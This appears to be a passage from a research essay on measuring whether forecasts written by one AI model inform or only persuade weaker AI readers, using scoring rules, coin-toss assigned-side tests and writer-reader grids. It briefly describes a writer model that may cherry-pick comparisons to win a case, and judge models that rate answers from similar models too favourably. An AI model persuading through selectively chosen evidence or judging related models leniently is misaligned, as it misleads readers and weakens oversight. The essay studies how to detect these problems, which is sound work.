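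This objection shows that a text can be informative even if the reader doesn't rely on it selectively. Suppose the writer forecasts 70% on every question, and 70% is the best forecast anyone could make. A reader that starts at 50% and adopts this number raises its forecast by 20 percentage points every time, whether the writer turns out to be right or wrong. Its reliance isn't selective, but its expected Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.21, the best possible score. The reader could rely on the writer selectively only if the text, or the reader's own knowledge, contained some clue to which forecasts were mistaken.

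Each question has only one outcome, which can't show which evidence was sound. If the ports bill fails, the figure of three bills in eleven may have been a fair comparison, or the writer may have picked the eleven bills to suit its case. Someone defending a persuasive writer can therefore attribute its successes to good evidence and its failures to bad luck. A large set of questions can show whether the writer's probabilities are well calibrated, but not whether its arguments are sound.

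Replaying Lee and colleagues' strategy game many times could help test whether the text informs or only persuades, because the replays would provide an estimate of an event's probability. The experimenter could then count the writer as right when its forecast was closer to that estimate than the reader's was.

The assigned-side test can be run without knowing the outcomes. The experimenter tells the reader that a coin toss decided which side the writer would argue. Because the toss has nothing to do with the event, the choice of side is not evidence about the outcome. A well-calibrated reader should raise its forecast when the case is stronger than it expected and lower it when the case is weaker. These changes should cancel out over many questions, leaving the same average forecast after cases for yes as after cases for no. If the averages are 72% and 45%, the 27-point difference is persuasion,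 even if the texts contain good evidence.

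## Comparing writers and readers of different ability

An experiment with one writer and one reader measures the gain for that pair only. Replacing either model can increase, reduce or eliminate the gain. Part of the reason is the capability gap, the difference between the two models' unaided scores on the questions used. But two pairs with the same gap can also give different results.

### Readers that are too weak or too strong

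A very weak reader may not manage the task at all. *Is Capability a Liability?* reports a test in which small models had to forecast quantities such as the number of measles cases in an American state, giving five points of a probability distribution in a set format. Llama-3.1-8B gave a usable answer for 67% of the measles series it attempted, and Qwen2.5-7B for only 40%. In most of the failures, the model discussed how to build a forecast but never gave one. Yet Qwen2.5-7B gave usable answers for 97% of a set of Covid series, so whether a model can do the task can depend on the questions.

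Yes-or-no questions require only a single probability, which is easier to produce than a distribution, so weaker models should be able to handle them. But a reader that can't understand the text won't benefit from it, whichever model wrote it, and an experimenter who didn't check comprehension might wrongly attribute the lack of improvement to the writer.

A strong reader has little room to improve. If the events are so uncertain that nobody could score better than 0.120, a reader that already scores 0.130 can gain at most 0.010. Detecting even that maximum gain would take about 1,100 questions, on the same assumptions that gave 500 for a gain of 0.015. An experiment that tests only a very weak reader and a very strong one may therefore find no gain for either, although a reader of intermediate ability would have benefited.

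The writer may also explain too little for a weaker reader. In the ports bill forecast, the remark that the upper house rises on 12 June is enough for a reader that sees why the recess matters. A weaker reader may need to be told that the bill can't pass once the house has risen. To test for this, the experimenter can ask the writer for two versions of each forecast, one for a specialist and one for a newcomer, with the same facts and the same probability. If the weak reader predicts better with the newcomer's version and the strong reader does equally well with both, the specialist's version left out steps that the weak reader needed.

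### When the gain and the share disagree

Suppose two closely matched models differ in score by 0.010, and reading the stronger model's text improves the weaker model's score by 0.006, which is 60% of the gap. In a less closely matched pair, the gap is 0.060 and the improvement is 0.024, or 40% of the gap. The second reader improves four times as much as the first, even though it recovers a smaller share of the gap.

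The reader gain is the right measure for deciding whether a written forecast is worth buying. The share of the gap recovered is more useful for judging how much of a writer's advantage reached the reader through the text. A writer that predicts very well but explains its predictions badly could produce the largest gain and still have a low share.

The close pair's share is also much less reliable. If each gap has a standard error of 0.006, the close pair's gap could plausibly be between −0.002 and 0.022, so the writer may not be the better forecaster. The distant pair's gap lies between 0.048 and 0.072, which is precise enough to divide by.

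When the writer is weaker than the reader, the sign of the share is misleading because a gain produces a negative share. If the writer scores 0.020 worse than the reader and the reader still gains 0.005, the formula gives −25%. The experimenter should therefore report the gain and both unaided scores for every pair, and add the share only where the confidence interval for the gap is well above zero.

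### A grid of writers and readers

A better design tests several writers with several readers on the same questions. It should include weaker writers, because a reader that gains as much from them as from stronger ones hasn't benefited from the stronger writers' ability. It should also include pairs of equal ability, in which a model reads a text written by a copy of itself or by a different model with a similar score.

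The grid below uses invented numbers to show the reader gain from redacted forecasts on 400 questions. The redaction removes the writers' probabilities. Otherwise every reader could copy them, and the grid would mostly rank the writers by their own accuracy.

| Reader | Score alone | Gain from small model's text | Gain from medium model's text | Gain from large model's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
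| Small model | 0.220 | 0.003 | 0.030 | 0.018 |
| Medium model | 0.180 | −0.004 | 0.004 | 0.026 |
| Large model | 0.140 | −0.006 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

The small model gains most from the medium model's text, while the medium model gains most from the large model's. An experimenter who tested only one of these two readers would therefore choose a different writer depending on which reader they used. Averaging over all three readers puts the large writer ahead, 0.016 to 0.012, but doesn't show that the medium writer is better for the small reader.

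Chance could also produce a reversal like this. Each comparison has a standard error of 0.006, as in the earlier example with 400 questions. The large writer's lead of 0.022 with the medium reader is clear, but the medium writer's lead of 0.012 with the small reader has a 95% confidence interval that barely excludes zero. The data are strong evidence that the choice of reader changes the size of the difference between the writers, but only weak evidence that it reverses their order.

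Pairing every writer with every reader takes less work than the number of pairs suggests, because each writer needs to write only once per question. For 400 questions, three writers and three readers require 1,200 texts and 4,800 answers, including the readers' unaided forecasts.

Real rankings may reverse less often than this. Roytburg and colleagues ranked their 12 writers by transfer utility separately for each reader, and the rankings from Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B correlated at 0.90. Rankings from a somewhat larger reader, OLMo-3-7B, correlated with those two at 0.80 to 0.96. On a smaller set of problems, the researchers also tried stronger readers, including some trained to reason, and their rankings correlated with Phi-3-Mini's at 0.74 to 0.93. This is good evidence that one weak reader can replace another when the problems have answers to check. Nobody seems to have tested this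 for forecasts.

### Stronger models that forecast worse

A model's general ability isn't enough to decide whether it should be the writer. *Is Capability a Liability?* compares about 30 models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, with their forecasts of quantities whose growth may accelerate and then suddenly stop. In the table, a positive correlation means that more capable models made better forecasts.

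| What the models forecast | Rank correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strategy game, nearest date | 0.67 |
| Strategy game, furthest date | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Simulated steady growth with a sudden fall | 0.61 |
| Covid cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 American cities, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 episodes of hyperinflation | −0.59 |
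| Measles cases, 2 weeks ahead | 0.64 |
| Measles cases, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |

The more capable models detected the accelerating growth and extrapolated it further. Their low estimates were similar to other models', but their high estimates followed the accelerating trend. When growth stopped, those high estimates were far too high.

The scoring rule matters here. The researchers used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier scores for every threshold (more than 100 cases, more than 101, and so on). Suppose there are 1,000 cases. A forecaster that gave a 10% chance of more than a million loses at least 0.01 at every threshold from 1,000 to a million, or about 10,000 in total. One that gave a 10% chance of more than 10,000 loses at least 90. The two could still have identical Brier scores at a single threshold of 2,000.

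On yes-or-no questions about the same game, more capable models did *better*, with a correlation of 0.45 between capability and performance. The researchers also converted the models' distributions for the game's more volatile quantities into yes-or-no forecasts. The correlation was 0.50 when they scored these forecasts with the Brier score, but −0.51 when they scored the original distributions with the CRPS.

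The researchers selected the Covid, house price and hyperinflation periods because growth had stopped, so these results don't show how often such failures occur. The measles data don't have this problem because they cover every season with enough records from 1928 to 1962. The correlations are also imprecise. The correlation for the game's furthest date has a 95% confidence interval from −0.72 to −0.02.

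A more capable model is still likely to forecast better in an experiment scored with the Brier score, but it may not if the questions ask how high prices or case numbers will go. The experimenter should therefore choose writers by their unaided scores in a pilot that uses the same kind of question and the same scoring rule.

A poor forecast can still contain a useful argument. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, it wrote that a currency reform might end the hyperinflation, but extrapolated the trend anyway. Its median estimates were about seven million times too high. A reader that gave reform a higher probability could have used this text to make a much better forecast than the writer did.

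### Why reading has to beat averaging

Two weaker models' combined forecasts can also beat a stronger model's, without either model reading anything. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, using past ForecastBench forecasts by 70 models, arranged in 16 overlapping groups that had answered the same questions. In each group, they combined the forecasts of every pair of weaker models and compared the result with the strongest model's score. They combined the forecasts in two ways, as a simple average and as a weighted sum with weights learned from half of the data.

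| Method | Groups where at least one weaker pair matched or beat the strongest model | Share of all 1,121 pairs that did so | Share of pairs that did at least as well as both their members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | 11 of 16 | 28% | 96% |
| Simple average | 8 of 16 | 6% | 66% |

The figure of 11 groups describes this result in the most favourable way, because the researchers picked the winning pairs using the same data they scored them on. Someone who had to choose a pair in advance would succeed less often. The researchers also used those data to pick the strongest model, which made it harder to beat.

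The learned weights didn't have to add up to one, so they could also correct a tendency to forecast too high. In one group, the best pair was Claude 3.5 Sonnet (weight 0.45) and Mistral Large (weight 0.23). If both models forecast 60%, the combined forecast was 41%. In nine of the 16 groups, the best pair's weights added up to about 0.8 or less.

Peng and colleagues checked how much such a correction could achieve without a second model. After they recalibrated each weaker model separately, the best of them matched the strongest model in 7 groups but matched the best pair in only 2, so the second forecast seems to have added information. But they didn't recalibrate the strongest model, so part of the pairs' advantage over it may come from the correction.

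A reader that sees the writer's probability can also combine it with its own forecast. The reader's prediction after seeing the full written forecast therefore has to be more accurate than the average of those two forecasts before the experimenter can credit the argument. If the experimenter has enough past questions to learn weights, the prediction should also be more accurate than the weighted combination.

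Averaging can even make a weaker writer look helpful. If *R* is the reader's unaided Brier score, *W* the writer's and *D* the mean squared distance between their forecasts, the simple average beats the reader alone whenever

*W* − *R* < *D*/2

In the invented grid, the medium model scores 0.180 and the small model 0.220. If their forecasts typically differ by 30 percentage points (*D* = 0.09), the average of the two forecasts scores 0.1775. The medium model would therefore gain 0.0025 from seeing the small model's probability, even though the small model is a much worse forecaster.

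### Errors that the writer and reader share

How much a reader can gain from a writer's forecasts depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose the writer's forecast is on the right side of 50% for 80 of 100 questions and the reader's own forecast is for 70. If their mistakes are unrelated, we should expect both to be wrong on only 6 questions, so a reader that always picked the better forecast would get 94 right. If both are wrong on 15, the same reader would get only 85 right, even though the capability gap is still 10 questions.

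Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of this overlap. In its simplest form, for questions with two possible answers, let *c* be the proportion of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong, and *e* the proportion expected by chance from their accuracy. The measure is

(*c* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

The score is 0 for models whose mistakes are unrelated and 1 for models that are always right and wrong together. In the example with 15 shared mistakes, *c* is 0.80 and *e* is 0.62, which gives 0.47. The full version also uses the models' probabilities and, on multiple-choice questions, distinguishes between different wrong answers.

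Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They compared only models from different developers, so the result doesn't come just from one company releasing several versions of the same model. If it holds for forecasting, two strong models may gain less from each other's forecasts than two weak models with the same gap in ability.

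Models also judge similar models more favourably. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Across nine judges, the preference for similar models remained after the researchers accounted for accuracy. A reader might therefore move its forecast further towards a related writer's without better reason, so each reader in a grid should have at least one equally accurate writer from another developer.

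A larger model can learn from a smaller one that differs from it. In another of Goel and colleagues' experiments, larger models trained on answers from small models that had already been trained on the task. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the small models' 79.2%, and they improved most on tasks where the two models' mistakes differed. Training on thousands of answers differs from reading one forecast, but the result is a good reason to include smaller writers in the grid.

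Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best combinations of models on Metaculus questions and found that many leading models made very similar predictions. Grok 4 contributed more than most because its predictions were less like the others'. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, concludes that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini are in effect "a single oracle with noise". Spiro reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the three models' errors on 568 Metaculus questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research.

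That conclusion is too strong. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, so both models' errors include the same outcome. Suppose half of the events happen and two forecasters independently pick random numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.86 even though their forecasts were unrelated. The published scores also imply that GPT-4o's and Claude's forecasts typically differed by about 25 percentage points. The average of their forecasts would have scored about 0.157, slightly better than Claude's 0.161, so GPT-4o's less accurate forecasts still contained some useful information that Claude's lacked.

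The simple form of Goel and colleagues' measure has a related problem when applied to forecasts. Two perfect forecasters who both say 70% will be wrong together on three questions in ten, and the measure will be 1 even though neither has made a mistake. Comparing both models with a better forecast, such as a market price neither has seen, is more informative. If the writer's and reader's forecasts are usually both above or both below the better forecast, the two models probably share a bias.

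Shared evidence can also make forecasts alike. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cites research in which models made larger revisions to their answers when each had received different evidence than when all had received the same evidence. Experimenters should therefore report how much of the writer's evidence the reader already had, as well as how similar the two models are.

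### Weak models in place of people

Experimenters may use a weak model as a substitute for a human reader. The best evidence for doing so is that people judged solutions more accurately after Kirchner and colleagues trained the writer to satisfy a small model. Carro and colleagues found evidence against it: debate helped their human judges but harmed the weakest model. Roytburg and colleagues didn't test their measure on people, and they warn that weak models and humans may find different things legible.

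People and models may share some biases. Spiro compared how far people and models tended to forecast too high or too low in each of five subjects. On questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release, the two sets of biases had a correlation of 0.87, but this is based on only five subjects (p = 0.053). On a smaller set of later questions, the correlation was −0.28.

Length is one reason to expect different results with human readers than with weak models. A model processes every word of a ten-page forecast, while a person may skim it or give up. Extra explanation that helps a weak model could therefore make the forecast less useful to a busy official. A person may also know the subject well but be bad at turning that knowledge into a probability, which is an unlikely combination in a small model.

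A small study with people can test whether the weak model is a reasonable substitute for human readers. The experimenter ranks four versions of the written forecasts by how much they help the weak model, then has a separate group of people read each version and make their own forecasts. Four versions have 24 possible orders, so the people's results would match the model's ranking by chance about 4% of the time. If the rankings agree, the experimenter has some reason to use the model to choose between similar texts. The texts could still help people by a very different amount than they help the model.

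### Wider gaps

Results from closely matched models may not extend to a much larger gap. In the invented grid, the small reader recovers 75% of its 0.040 gap with the medium writer. The same share of its 0.080 gap with the large writer would be 0.060, but it gains only 0.018. An experimenter can test whether results extend to the widest pair by predicting that pair's result from the others before running it.

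Widening the gap with a weaker reader is also different from widening it with a stronger writer. The uncertainty of the events limits how well any writer can forecast, so once the best writers approach that limit, the gap in Brier scores can grow only if the reader gets weaker. Testing a current writer with ever weaker readers shows what happens when readers can't follow the text, but not what a fixed reader, or a person, would gain from a far more capable writer whose arguments are harder to check. To study that, the experimenter should keep the reader the same and add each new generation of writers to the grid.
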